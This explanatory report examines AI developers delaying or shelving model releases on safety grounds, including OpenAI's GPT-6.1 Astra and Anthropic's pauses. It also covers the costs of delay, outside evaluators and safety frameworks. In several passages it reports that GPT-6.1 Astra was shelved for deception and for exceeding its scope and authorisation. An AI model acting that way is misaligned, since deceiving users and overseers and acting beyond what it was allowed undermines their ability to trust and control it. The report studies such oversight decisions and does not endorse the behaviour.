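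The researchers quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision but could not properly assess it. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

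Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it had failed would not necessarily fix the underlying problem. OpenAI would need evidence that any improvement carried over to new situations. Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra at a later date could therefore be harder than Jain's remark about narrowly missing the bar suggests. Gangwar writes that the company was expected to focus on making future models safer, but that a later release remained possible.

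### Anthropic's pause on new models

Amodei disclosed the release pause in his essay of 30 November 2026. Johnson quotes him as saying that Anthropic had found its misuse classifiers "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic could keep selling its existing models with the classifiers it had, because weaker models need less protection.

The release pause followed a specific finding about the classifiers, whereas Amodei called the pretraining delay proactive and said no safety incident had caused it. The release pause is therefore a better example of a developer acting on late evidence. According to Nolan, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that the company had fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities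 in its internal systems. Those fixes make it harder to steal a model but do little to stop a customer from misusing one, so they don't show how close Anthropic was to ending the release pause.

It is hard to judge how much Anthropic gave up. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. Amodei did not name the models he was holding back or give their planned release dates. The pause might already have lasted days or weeks when he announced it.

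### Two less certain cases

Meta and Google also changed their plans in 2026, but too little is public for a useful comparison. In September, ETV Bharat reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said the company delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the whole industry did not need to slow down, which supported his argument that companies could manage the risks themselves. It is unclear what launch date Meta had planned or how long the delay lasted.

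United Daily News reported in October that Google had shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro. By then Google had announced a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon. Google may have dropped the older model because of its behaviour, because it performed badly, or because a better one was nearly ready. Without a clear reason from Google, counting this as a safety decision would be a mistake.

### Comparing the cases

The table gives the open-weight model two rows because OpenAI postponed it twice for different reasons.

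| Case | Kind of date | Notice before it | Stated reason | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT voice mode (feature) | Loose public window, and an internal target of late June 2024 | A few days before the internal target | Refusing certain content, user experience and server capacity | About a month | Released in stages from 30 July 2024 |
| Recall (feature) | Public day, 18 June 2024 | Five days | Quality and security | Five months for testers, ten for everyone | Released after a redesign |
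| Open-weight model, first delay | Loose public window, with June 2025 expected | Up to 20 days before the end of June | Unexpected research result | A few weeks | Postponed again |
| Open-weight model, second delay | Public window of "later this summer", and an internal target of mid-July 2025 | Three to seven days before the internal target | More safety tests | About three weeks | Released on 5 August 2025 |
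| ChatGPT adult mode (feature) | Public month, December 2025, then the first quarter of 2026 | Five days before the quarter ended | Research on effects on users, and a focus on other products | Over eight months by September 2026 | On hold with no date |
| Mythos-class models | No public date known | None needed | Stronger safeguards against hacking | About four months | Released in June 2026 with safeguards |
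| GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal target, October 2026 | Three days before October began | Deception and exceeding its scope | Open-ended | Shelved with no new date |
| Anthropic's new frontier models | No public date known | Unknown | Misuse classifiers not good enough | Open-ended | Still paused on 30 November 2026 |

Of these cases, only Recall had an exact public release date. Every other public promise was a window, a month or a vague phrase, which gave the developer some flexibility. Developers gave less than a week's notice of the voice mode delay, the Recall delay, the second open-weight delay and the indefinite hold on adult mode. They may have hoped until the last moment to meet the date, or put off giving bad news. Short notice is also consistent with decisive evidence arriving late, but only the Recall case has a public record of new evidence appearing between the promise and the delay.

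Three of the four products with a public date were features. The products without one were all frontier models, whose developers mostly cited hacking, deception or other dangerous behaviour. Because the two groups differ in these other ways, the table does not show that public promises shorten delays or make an eventual release more likely.

Delays that came with public promises were not consistently shorter. Recall took ten months to reach everyone, while Anthropic held Mythos back for about four months. A more convincing pattern is that a delay tends to be short when the developer has a defined piece of work to finish. OpenAI resumed its open-weight release after a few weeks of extra tests, but adult mode stalled when the company said it first wanted to understand how such chats affect people, which could take years.

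Developers with the greatest doubts about a model may also avoid naming a release date, in which case the difficult models will tend to be those without one. A developer that has not announced a model can wait for months and disclose the delay when it chooses, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

### Cancelling a model after promising a day

There appears to be no documented case of a developer publicly promising an exact release day for a model and then cancelling it on safety grounds. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds, but the October target was internal and the company may still release the model. Adult mode was promised publicly, but it was a feature, the promise specified only a month, and its developer had several reasons for stopping. Recall had a promised day, and Microsoft eventually released it.

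Developers do abandon announced models for other reasons. OpenAI presented its o3 model in December 2024 and said it planned to release the model in early 2025. In February, Altman announced that OpenAI would include o3's technology in GPT-5 instead of releasing o3 separately, because it wanted a simpler range of products. He reversed this decision in April, and OpenAI released o3 that month. In late April 2025, Elon Musk said that his company xAI would give some subscribers an early version of Grok 3.5 the following week. It never did, and xAI launched Grok 4 in July.

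Developers also miss release dates for ordinary reasons. Musk had said that Grok 3 would arrive by the end of 2024, but xAI launched it in February 2025. Apple delayed its rebuilt Siri assistant for much longer. A developer can evidently miss a public date, or drop an announced model, and continue operating. If it can do this to simplify its product range, it can presumably do so for safety, although admitting that a model is dangerous may worry customers more than saying it needs polishing.

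The lack of a safety cancellation is weak evidence that developers would refuse to make one, because they may rarely have faced the choice. Suppose only five models have had a serious problem emerge after their release date was promised, and developers cancelled none of them. If developers cancelled 45% of the time in such cases, there would still be a 5% chance of no cancellations in five. The real number of cases is unknown and could be smaller.

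Cancelling is also seldom a developer's best option, even when it takes a problem seriously. Postponing gives it time to attempt a repair, and a newer model may be ready before the repair is finished. The developer can then release the newer model and drop the older one without announcing it. GPT-6.1 Astra could go unreleased in this way without OpenAI ever deciding to cancel it. Cancellations are therefore a poorer measure of how developers respond to warnings than whether they keep a dangerous model from customers for as long as the danger lasts.

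### Having something else to launch

OpenAI still had plenty to show at DevDay without GPT-6.1 Astra, and Reece quotes its promise of more than 20 launches. One of them was GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model that came out on 29 September, the day after OpenAI shelved Astra. The headline of Wheatley (2026), *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price*, suggests that many customers could use Sol instead of Astra. GPT-6 Astra was also still available, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before.

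A developer loses less by postponing a model if it can release a substitute. Suppose postponing would cost $100 million in sales, but a smaller model would keep 60% of them, reducing the loss to $40 million. Suppose also that the postponed model may have a flaw that would cause $2 billion of harm, and that a delay has a 50% chance of removing it. The developer should then postpone if it thinks the flaw is more than 4% likely, compared with 10% without the substitute. If the developer would pay for only a tenth of the harm, the thresholds rise to 40% with the substitute and 100% without it, so a strong warning might lead it to postpone only if it has a substitute.

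The other cases fit this pattern, since Microsoft had its laptops, ChatGPT had an older voice feature, and Anthropic had other Claude models to sell while it held back Mythos. But large developers almost always have something else to sell, even when they launch on time. To show that substitutes make delay more likely, researchers would need cases where a developer received an equally serious warning but had nothing comparable to offer. The nearest example is the first Claude in 2022. Anthropic held it back despite having no earlier chatbot on the market, so a substitute isn't essential.

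A substitute can also have the same flaw as the model it replaces. Models in one family may share training data and methods, so a tendency to exceed instructions could appear in both GPT-6.1 models. The smaller one might have a weaker tendency or be less able to do damage. OpenAI's decision to launch Sol implies that it found the model acceptable, but this is the company's own judgement, as is its decision to shelve Astra.

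### Cases that never became public

The reasons in the table come almost entirely from the developers, who can choose the most flattering explanation when several are true. Wanting to make a model safer sounds better than finding it too slow or too expensive. This affects the Mythos case in particular. The adult mode case is a useful check because different reports of the same decision gave quite different reasons. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat more convincing, since the company admitted to specific failures that made its own product look bad. But its models' behaviour had already attracted criticism, so being seen to stop a launch had some value too.

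A bigger problem is that the public hears about delays much more often than about overruled warnings. Suppose developers receive 20 serious warnings shortly before launches. They postpone six launches and announce five of the delays. They overrule the other 14 warnings, and only one of these reaches the press. The public then knows of six warnings, five of which led to delays, so developers appear to heed 83% of warnings when they actually heeded 30%.

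The public record can also undercount delays, because a developer that delays an unannounced launch has no need to tell anyone. The warning about Claude 3.7 Sonnet is public because Bloomberg Businessweek reported on a Slack message that Amodei had received. Without that report, this example of a warning that worked would probably have stayed inside the company. Other developers may have had several similar cases that outsiders haven't heard about.

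## What a delay costs, and whether outsiders can believe it

Developers often describe their delays as expensive, and outsiders have little way of checking. The threshold rule treats the losses from a delay as a single sum, but a developer can lose sales, its lead over rivals, the trust of customers and partners, and money in court. The losses in sales and lead grow for as long as the delay lasts, whether or not anybody knew the date. The loss of trust and the legal claims depend on what the developer promised and whether anyone paid for it.

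### Lost sales and lost lead

*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, which is about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would have raised sales by 5%, delaying it for six weeks would cost Anthropic roughly $390 million in revenue. The lost profit would be smaller, because serving those customers costs money and some of them would still buy the model when it came out.

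A developer has to keep paying some large bills during a delay. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, Anthropic must pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. Spread evenly, that is between $5 billion and $7.5 billion every six weeks. Very little of that is a cost of postponing one model, since Anthropic can use the chips for its existing models or for other research.

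Losing the lead can cost a developer sales long after a delay ends. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which thezvi considers slow for the company and blames partly on customers disliking several of its models when OpenAI's were impressive.

In his October post, which Constantin quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in the November essay Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial", because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the usual gap is three months, the delay was half of it.

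Investor research gives a rough check on the first claim. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of a model's ability, at six to twelve months. On that estimate, a four-month hold would shrink a lead by 21% to 37%, which fits Amodei's description. However, PitchBook expects customers to stay longer than the lead lasts, because many have built Anthropic's coding tool into their own systems and would find it hard to switch. A developer can therefore keep most of its existing customers even if it loses much of its lead.

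A developer that keeps a model from customers can still use it to build the next one. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, studied Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff with access to the most capable unreleased model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The figure comes from informal polls and interviews and may well be too high. But even a much smaller benefit would mean that a developer that delays a release loses less of its research lead than of its commercial lead.

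By contrast, Anthropic lost few sales at first when it delayed its next pretraining run, because it could go on selling its existing models. But its researchers had to wait longer for a better model. Business Today reported that smaller research projects continued, so the company probably lost less than six weeks of progress. Lifland estimates that the delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which also suggests that "very substantial" may be too strong, although the estimate does not directly measure Anthropic's lead over its rivals.

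### Why companies announce products early

A developer could avoid breaking public promises by never making any. Companies nevertheless announce products early to make buyers wait and to discourage rivals.

Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, modelled the first of these motives. They considered technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them, such as computer operating systems, in a market where new customers arrive over time. If a company announces a new, incompatible technology before it is ready, some customers wait for it instead of buying the old one. The old technology then has fewer users when the new one arrives, so the new one may succeed where it would otherwise have failed. Farrell and Saloner showed that this can leave users worse off overall, partly because people who have already bought the old technology are left in a network that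 has stopped growing.

AI models benefit less directly from having many users, but a business that has built software around one model may not want to switch for a while. Suppose a company can buy a rival's model worth $10,000 a month to it today, or wait three months for a new one worth $16,000 a month. It will keep whichever it chooses until two years from now.

| Choice | Months of use | Total value |
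|---|---|---|
| Buy the rival's model today | 24 | $240,000 |
| Wait, and the new model arrives on time | 21 | $336,000 |
| Wait, and the new model arrives nine months late | 12 | $192,000 |

If those are the only possibilities, the customer should wait whenever it thinks the new model has more than a one-in-three chance of arriving on time. The developer gains a sale by naming the date, but if the model is nine months late, the customer ends up $48,000 worse off than if it had bought the rival's model. A customer who remembers this may not wait next time, which would make the developer's future announcements less effective. A two-week delay would hardly matter to this customer.

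Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) examined the second motive in *Truth or Consequences*, a study of vaporware, or software that arrived later than its makers had announced. In their model, a company may announce an unrealistically early date to deter a rival from entering the market. They also analysed software companies' announcements and concluded that some companies had probably misled people on purpose.

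Announcing a model early to deter competitors seems less likely to work among the largest AI developers, which have invested too much to give up. They may hurry instead, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-4o before Google's conference. An early announcement can therefore put pressure on a rival's safety testing as well as the developer's own.

Deliberately optimistic dates also make safety delays harder to interpret. A developer that never expected to meet its date could later say it needed more safety tests, and outsiders who didn't know its real schedule would credit it with a sacrifice it hadn't made.

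### How investors react to late products

The best-known estimate of how much delays cost comes from ordinary companies. *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm* (Hendricks and Singhal, 1997) studied 101 announcements of late products by publicly traded companies. It used an event study, which compares how a share price moved around an announcement with how it would normally have moved, given the rest of the market. On average, the delay announcements reduced a company's market value by 5.25%.

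In a larger 2008 study of about 450 companies, *The Effect of Product Introduction Delays on Operating Performance*, the same researchers found that companies with late products became less profitable than similar companies. This supports their earlier result but doesn't replicate it, because the 2008 study measured profits instead of investors' immediate reaction.

The 5.25% may overstate the cost of a typical delay. Researchers can study only the delays that companies announce, and a company is more likely to announce a serious delay than a slip of a few days. Investors may also take a late product as a sign of wider problems, such as poor management or a design that doesn't work. The fall in value would then partly reflect problems that the delay revealed but did not cause.

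Anthropic's stock-market listing valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. If its shares fell by the average 5.25%, the company would lose about $79 billion in market value, some 200 times the revenue lost in the six-week example. For a fall that large, investors would have to believe that the delay had revealed a much more serious problem, or that losing the lead would hurt Anthropic for years.

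Investors may also interpret a safety delay differently from an ordinary one. They might worry that the model will never be safe enough to sell, or they might conclude that it is unusually capable and that its developer is careful, in which case the shares could rise. Hendricks and Singhal's average can't distinguish these reactions, and there is little share-price evidence about AI models because most AI developers have been private or small parts of much larger companies.

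### Apple and the missing Siri features

Apple's delay of new Siri features shows how a late AI feature can lead to legal claims. In June 2024 the company demonstrated a more personal version of its voice assistant that would understand what was on a user's device and act within apps. It advertised these features when it launched the iPhone 16 in September. Engadget's *Apple will pay $250 million for failing to deliver its AI-powered Siri* notes that Apple did not admit they would be late until March 2025, more than five months after the phone went on sale. Apple then withdrew the advertisements.

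Customers sued Apple for false advertising and unfair competition, arguing that they had bought phones for features that did not exist. The two sides agreed to settle in December 2025, and the terms became public in May 2026. Apple agreed to pay $250 million without admitting wrongdoing. According to MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action* (2026), the settlement covers people in the US who bought any iPhone 16 model or either iPhone 15 Pro model between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025. Owners would receive $25 per phone, or up to $95 if few people filed claims.

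The claims website was open by September, and buyers have until 21 December 2026 to apply, according to AppleInsider's *Claim your $25 in Apple's $250 million settlement over delayed Siri features* (2026). In November, lawyers told the court that claimants would probably get at least $61 per phone, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026). At that rate, the whole $250 million fund would cover about 4 million phones, and fewer after legal fees. A shareholder sued Apple in June 2025, alleging that it misled investors about the features, and the customers' settlement doesn't resolve that claim.

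The $250 million settlement is less than a day's profit for Apple, and the payments may not restore its customers' trust. Tsai (2026), in *Delayed Siri Features Settlement*, wrote that a $25 payment was little consolation to someone who had bought a phone costing at least $800 for features that never arrived. He added that returning the phone months later would not help much, because the buyer had probably got rid of their old phone.

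The claims were about what Apple told people while selling phones. Apple could have postponed the features with much less legal risk if it had never advertised them, or if it had withdrawn the advertisements as soon as it doubted the date. Releasing unfinished features on time would not have removed the risk, since customers could still have complained that Siri did not work as advertised. The case gives a developer a reason to announce a delay early, but little reason to launch something it considers unsafe.

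Most AI developers are less exposed in this way. Someone who pays $20 for a month of ChatGPT because OpenAI has promised a new model can cancel the next month, whereas an iPhone buyer has already spent hundreds of dollars. A business that signs a year-long contract for a promised model has a stronger claim, although the contract may allow for delays. A serious accident could cost far more than any of these payments, but a developer can estimate the cost of a refund much more easily.

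### Whether caution improves a reputation

Amodei argues that caution attracts staff and customers, but his October post contains some evidence against this. Constantin reports that Anthropic's rivals sometimes try to win customers by pointing out how strict Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse are. Those customers presumably want a model that refuses less, so Anthropic's caution makes it less attractive to them.

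A good reputation for safety may also depend on staying among the leading companies. Amodei says in his second essay that his "Race to the Top" works best for the leading company, because others have more reason to copy it. If Anthropic lost its lead because of a delay, it could therefore have less of the influence it hoped to gain by being careful.

People who care most about AI safety don't always reward delays either. Amodei wrote the October post in reply to a safety advocate, and Tech Trenches reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared Anthropic was not a safe developer. They may have disagreed with the company about other matters, or thought its delays were too small.

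An expensive delay can be what economists call a costly signal, an action that a careless company would not find worth copying. Suppose a six-week delay costs $390 million and earns goodwill worth $300 million. A careful developer also expects the extra safety work to save it $200 million, so it comes out $110 million ahead. A careless developer doesn't value the safety work and would lose $90 million by delaying, so it launches on time.

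Outsiders can tell the two developers apart if they can check the delay. Otherwise, the careless one can claim to have waited six weeks when its schedule never changed, and gain the same goodwill. Customers and employees would then have good reason to doubt both announcements. The credibility of a safety delay therefore matters to careful developers, who get less credit for a real sacrifice when other companies can easily fake one.

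### Anthropic's shares on 30 November 2026

Anthropic's shares ended 15.9% higher on the day Amodei published his second essay. Earlier that day, HuffPost Greece (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that they were up 8% at $99, which implies a previous close of about $92. Investors did not punish the company the way Hendricks and Singhal's average would suggest, but it is impossible to say whether they rewarded it for the delay.

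Index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI, a company that compiles stock-market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading. Other investors could anticipate this and buy first. But forced buying doesn't guarantee a rise. The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) reports that SpaceX shares fell nearly 7% in July on the day they joined another index, the Nasdaq 100. So nobody can subtract a known index effect from the 15.9% and attribute the rest to Amodei.

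The shares had also been moving a great deal before the essay. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) reports that they first traded at $111.50 on 19 November, after an issue price of $83, and fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November. They then rose about 24% to their pre-essay price. An event study normally uses many months of trading to estimate how a share behaves, but Anthropic's had traded on only six days.

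Investors also already knew about a training delay, which Anthropic had disclosed in its share prospectus on 26 October. That was more than three weeks before the listing, so the opening price could already have reflected the delay. The new information on 30 November included the pause on general releases and Amodei's proposals for legislation. OpenAI published its own essay about keeping control of AI the same day. Some investors may have liked the prospect of rules for the whole industry, which would stop rivals from overtaking a company that slowed down.

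### The case against taking the delay at face value

Tech Trenches makes the most detailed sceptical argument about Anthropic's training delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the new run start, and Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough. Anthropic also kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 coming out ten days after Amodei's first essay calling for slower progress, and updates to Fable and Mythos ten days before the company's listing.

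The newsletter also lists warnings published close to financial events or product launches. One is an article about AI building itself, which Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark co-wrote and which came out on 4 June, three days after the company confidentially filed for its listing. The list also includes the first pacing essay, because Opus 5.5 followed it, and the second, which came 11 days after the shares began trading. The author admits he cannot prove anyone chose these dates deliberately.

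Warnings that come close to a launch or funding round are weaker evidence of deliberate timing than they look, because large AI developers launch products and raise money so often. If a company had 12 such events spread evenly over a year, about three-quarters of all days would fall within 11 days of one. If it published three warnings on random days, there would be about a 43% chance that all three fell that close to an event. Stronger evidence would be an internal message asking for a warning before a launch, or a warning that the company had ready but held back for months.

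The complaint that nobody saw the original date is harder to answer, because it would apply even if Amodei had published the essay in a quiet month. Anthropic might have chosen the November date only as a hopeful target. The computing capacity or training data might not have been ready, in which case the company would have given up little by delaying for security. Outsiders could not tell a sincere safety delay from an ordinary late start.

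### What the prospectus supports

Anthropic's best reply is that it told investors about a delay before it told the public. In its prospectus, the company said it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to better protect its weights from theft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned about its revenue growth as well as about losing ground to competitors.

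Under US law, people who buy shares in an offering can sue the company if its prospectus contains a false statement that matters to investors, and they generally do not have to prove intent to deceive. A made-up delay would therefore have been a serious legal risk for Anthropic. For this reason, even Tech Trenches accepts that the company did move something.

The timing also makes the delay more believable. Anthropic disclosed it five weeks before the essay, so Amodei did not invent it on 30 November for good publicity. This assumes that the prospectus and the essay describe the same delay. They probably do, since six weeks is more than a month and both mention the theft of weights, but the essay also gives better alignment as a reason. Anthropic may have added that reason later or left it out of the shorter account for investors.

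Companies about to sell shares also have reason to play down anything that might reduce their profits. thezvi thinks Anthropic did this throughout the prospectus, and notes that it told investors it would not unilaterally slow frontier AI development. An admission that it had already delayed one training run is more believable in a prospectus than in an essay about responsible development.

However, risk disclosures also protect a company from lawsuits, so it has a reason to list every problem it can think of. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, a specialist in stock-market listings, who says long lists are common. The disclosure is therefore good evidence that Anthropic delayed the start of training, but weaker evidence that the delay was expensive. Legal liability also does little to ensure that Anthropic disclosed its full motive. If it had two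 reasons for waiting and mentioned only security, investors would struggle to prove that it had misled them.

### What outside evaluators can check

Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outside specialists with access similar to an employee's. Amodei promised this in September and confirmed in the second essay that the evaluators had started. The evaluators could answer some of the sceptics' objections, but some parts of a delay are much easier to check than others.

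| Part of the delay | Evidence that would help | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Original start date | Schedules and chip bookings from before the decision | Evaluators who can read internal documents |
| Whether training could have started then | Records of when the data, code and chips were ready | The same evaluators |
| New start date | Training logs | Evaluators, and perhaps the cloud provider |
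| Security work during the delay | Attempts to break through the new protections | Security specialists |
| Reason for the delay | Messages from the time of the decision | Evaluators, in part |
| Readiness to resume | Test results and expert judgement | Evaluators, who may disagree with the company |
| Pause on releases | Dates on which models were finished, and what is on sale | Evaluators for the dates, anyone for what is on sale |

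METR's assessment shows that outsiders can establish at least some of these dates. The Indian Express reports that METR published the dates when Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, listed under codenames, with the latest finished in September or October. Someone with similar access could compare such dates with the releases and estimate how long Anthropic had kept each model from customers. The comparison would not show when Anthropic had planned to release them. METR's work also ended on 29 October, before the pretraining run's original start date in November.

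The kind of evidence matters as much as the access. When METR reviewed an earlier risk report in 2025, it received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed staff. Existing documents are the most useful for checking a delay, because employees wrote them before they needed to persuade anyone that the company had made a sacrifice. Even honest staff interviewed in December could misremember what everyone had planned in September.

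Outsiders who get this access may not be able to publish what they find. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. They were allowed to disclose the removal and whether their conclusions depended on the missing evidence. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said they protected commercial secrets and kept rivals from learning how to go faster. A start date gives away much less than a training method, so Anthropic would have a weaker reason to remove it.

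Independence is another difficulty. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations but receives access to models from the companies it studies. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to continue may hesitate to embarrass that developer. McCandlish also said that METR's assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators' work, so METR's findings don't show how freely those evaluators will be able to report.

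METR has at least disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An evaluator could disagree in the same way if Anthropic declared its security ready in January. Anthropic would still decide when to end the delay, but outsiders would have a second opinion on whether it had done so too early.

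## Safety policies and laws that can stop a release

A developer's own safety framework can keep a model off the market if the company follows it. A government can also do this if it has the legal power to intervene. Outside evaluators can publicly disagree with the developer, but they can't stop the release.

### When a safety promise meets a launch date

A developer's promises about release dates and safeguards can conflict when tests show that a model needs a safeguard that won't be ready in time. Suppose a developer has promised a model for 15 June, and on 5 June its testers find that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Its safety framework requires a filter for such requests, and the engineers need until 1 July to finish it. The developer can postpone the release, or it can launch on time with most biology questions blocked, which roughly keeps both promises. It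 can also decide that the test was inconclusive, that the unfinished filter is good enough, or that the framework is too strict.

Those last choices keep the release date by compromising the safety promise, and outsiders may not notice. Customers know straight away if a model is late, but only a few employees can judge whether a filter is good enough. The developer also wrote the framework and can amend it. A safety promise is therefore easier to relax than a public date, especially if the promise is vaguely worded.

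Developers may not always put a release date ahead of their safety frameworks. OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra based on preliminary results, though the model had no public release date. There appears to be no well-documented case of a developer choosing between an exact public date for a model and a clear rule in its framework. Most of the evidence about which commitment developers would break comes from how they write their frameworks and when they change them.

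### What three frameworks require

Safety frameworks became standard after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each promised to publish one. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company chose for itself. There was no penalty for breaking this promise.

| Framework | Needed before release | Who decides | Room for exceptions |
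|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, July 2026 | Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, and an argument that the benefits justify the risks | Senior executives, with a role for the board and the company's trust | Anthropic does not promise to meet its industry-wide recommendations alone |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm from a High-capability model | The chief executive or a delegate, after advice from an internal group | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards |
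| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3, September 2025 | A reasoned case that the risks are acceptable, for a model that reaches a critical capability level | An internal governance body | Google may not adopt some measures if other developers do not |

OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A High-capability model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a Critical one needs them during development too. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which leadership can reject. The board can overturn leadership's decision. Before using the exception for a rival's model, OpenAI has to confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment. It also promises to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

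Google DeepMind defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a serious risk of severe harm without extra protection. They cover weapons and hacking, harmful manipulation of people, and AI that speeds up AI research. When a model reaches one, its developers write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that they have made the risk acceptable. The model can't become generally available until the safety case is approved. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the 2025 version of the policy also calls for a review before large internal deployments.

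Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks every leading developer should do, and the two can differ greatly. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that developers show that even a well-funded team could not misuse or steal the model. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of request, and to advise policymakers. It does not commit to stopping if those protections fall short of the recommendation.

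Anthropic periodically publishes Risk Reports, which must explain whether the benefits of training or releasing its models justify the risks. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*, thezvi describes points at which senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, can veto a large advance in capability. The trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

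All three frameworks rely mainly on people to judge whether a safeguard is sufficient or an argument is strong, rather than on fixed launch criteria of the kind Yamada and Osaki studied. Anthropic's reason is that nobody yet knows exactly which tests will show that a model has become dangerous. For example, one of its thresholds is AI that doubles the rate of AI progress. Nobody could confirm that in the week before a launch, though Anthropic may act if it only expects it to happen.

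All three companies can also take their rivals' behaviour into account. There is a sound argument for this, since a delay prevents less harm when attackers can use a rival's model instead. But a company also loses more by waiting after a rival launches, so the launch can both increase the pressure to keep a release date and lower the standard the model has to meet.

### Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023 to 2026

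In the first version of its policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay deployment if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. The policy grouped those measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter measures for more dangerous models.

The pledge had exceptions well before 2026. The May 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model that had passed a dangerous-capability threshold to be released only with the safeguards of the next level, ASL-3. If Anthropic could not implement these immediately, it could use other measures to make the risk acceptable in the meantime. From October 2024, a footnote also allowed Anthropic to consider lowering its requirements if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection.

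Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise to stop. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the main consequence was that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released one that was as good or better.

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while others continued, it argues in the policy, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to study the most capable models. Anthropic accepts that this situation had not yet arisen when it changed the pledge.

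Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change within Anthropic, thinks it was a mistake to make specific commitments originally. He prefers ambitious goals that the company reports on publicly. He was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments, as thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In its own review, Anthropic concluded that the policy had pushed it to build better safeguards and encouraged rivals to publish frameworks, but had not produced agreement about how dangerous particular models were, and that governments had moved slowly.

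thezvi's main objection is that people relied on the old promises when they made important decisions. Breaking them makes it harder for developers to trust each other, or for governments to trust developers, when a future agreement depends on it. He gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to choose between a model and the pledge. But he reads version 3.0 as a plan that the company can revise at any time, and thinks its value depends on whether people trust Anthropic.

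The defence is much stronger for a long pause than for a short postponement. A company that stopped for two years might well lose its influence to less careful rivals, while one that waited three weeks to finish a filter would lose some sales and a little of its lead but stay at the frontier. Anthropic could have dropped its promise to pause indefinitely and kept a promise to postpone a release for a limited time, such as 60 days, if a required safeguard was not ready.

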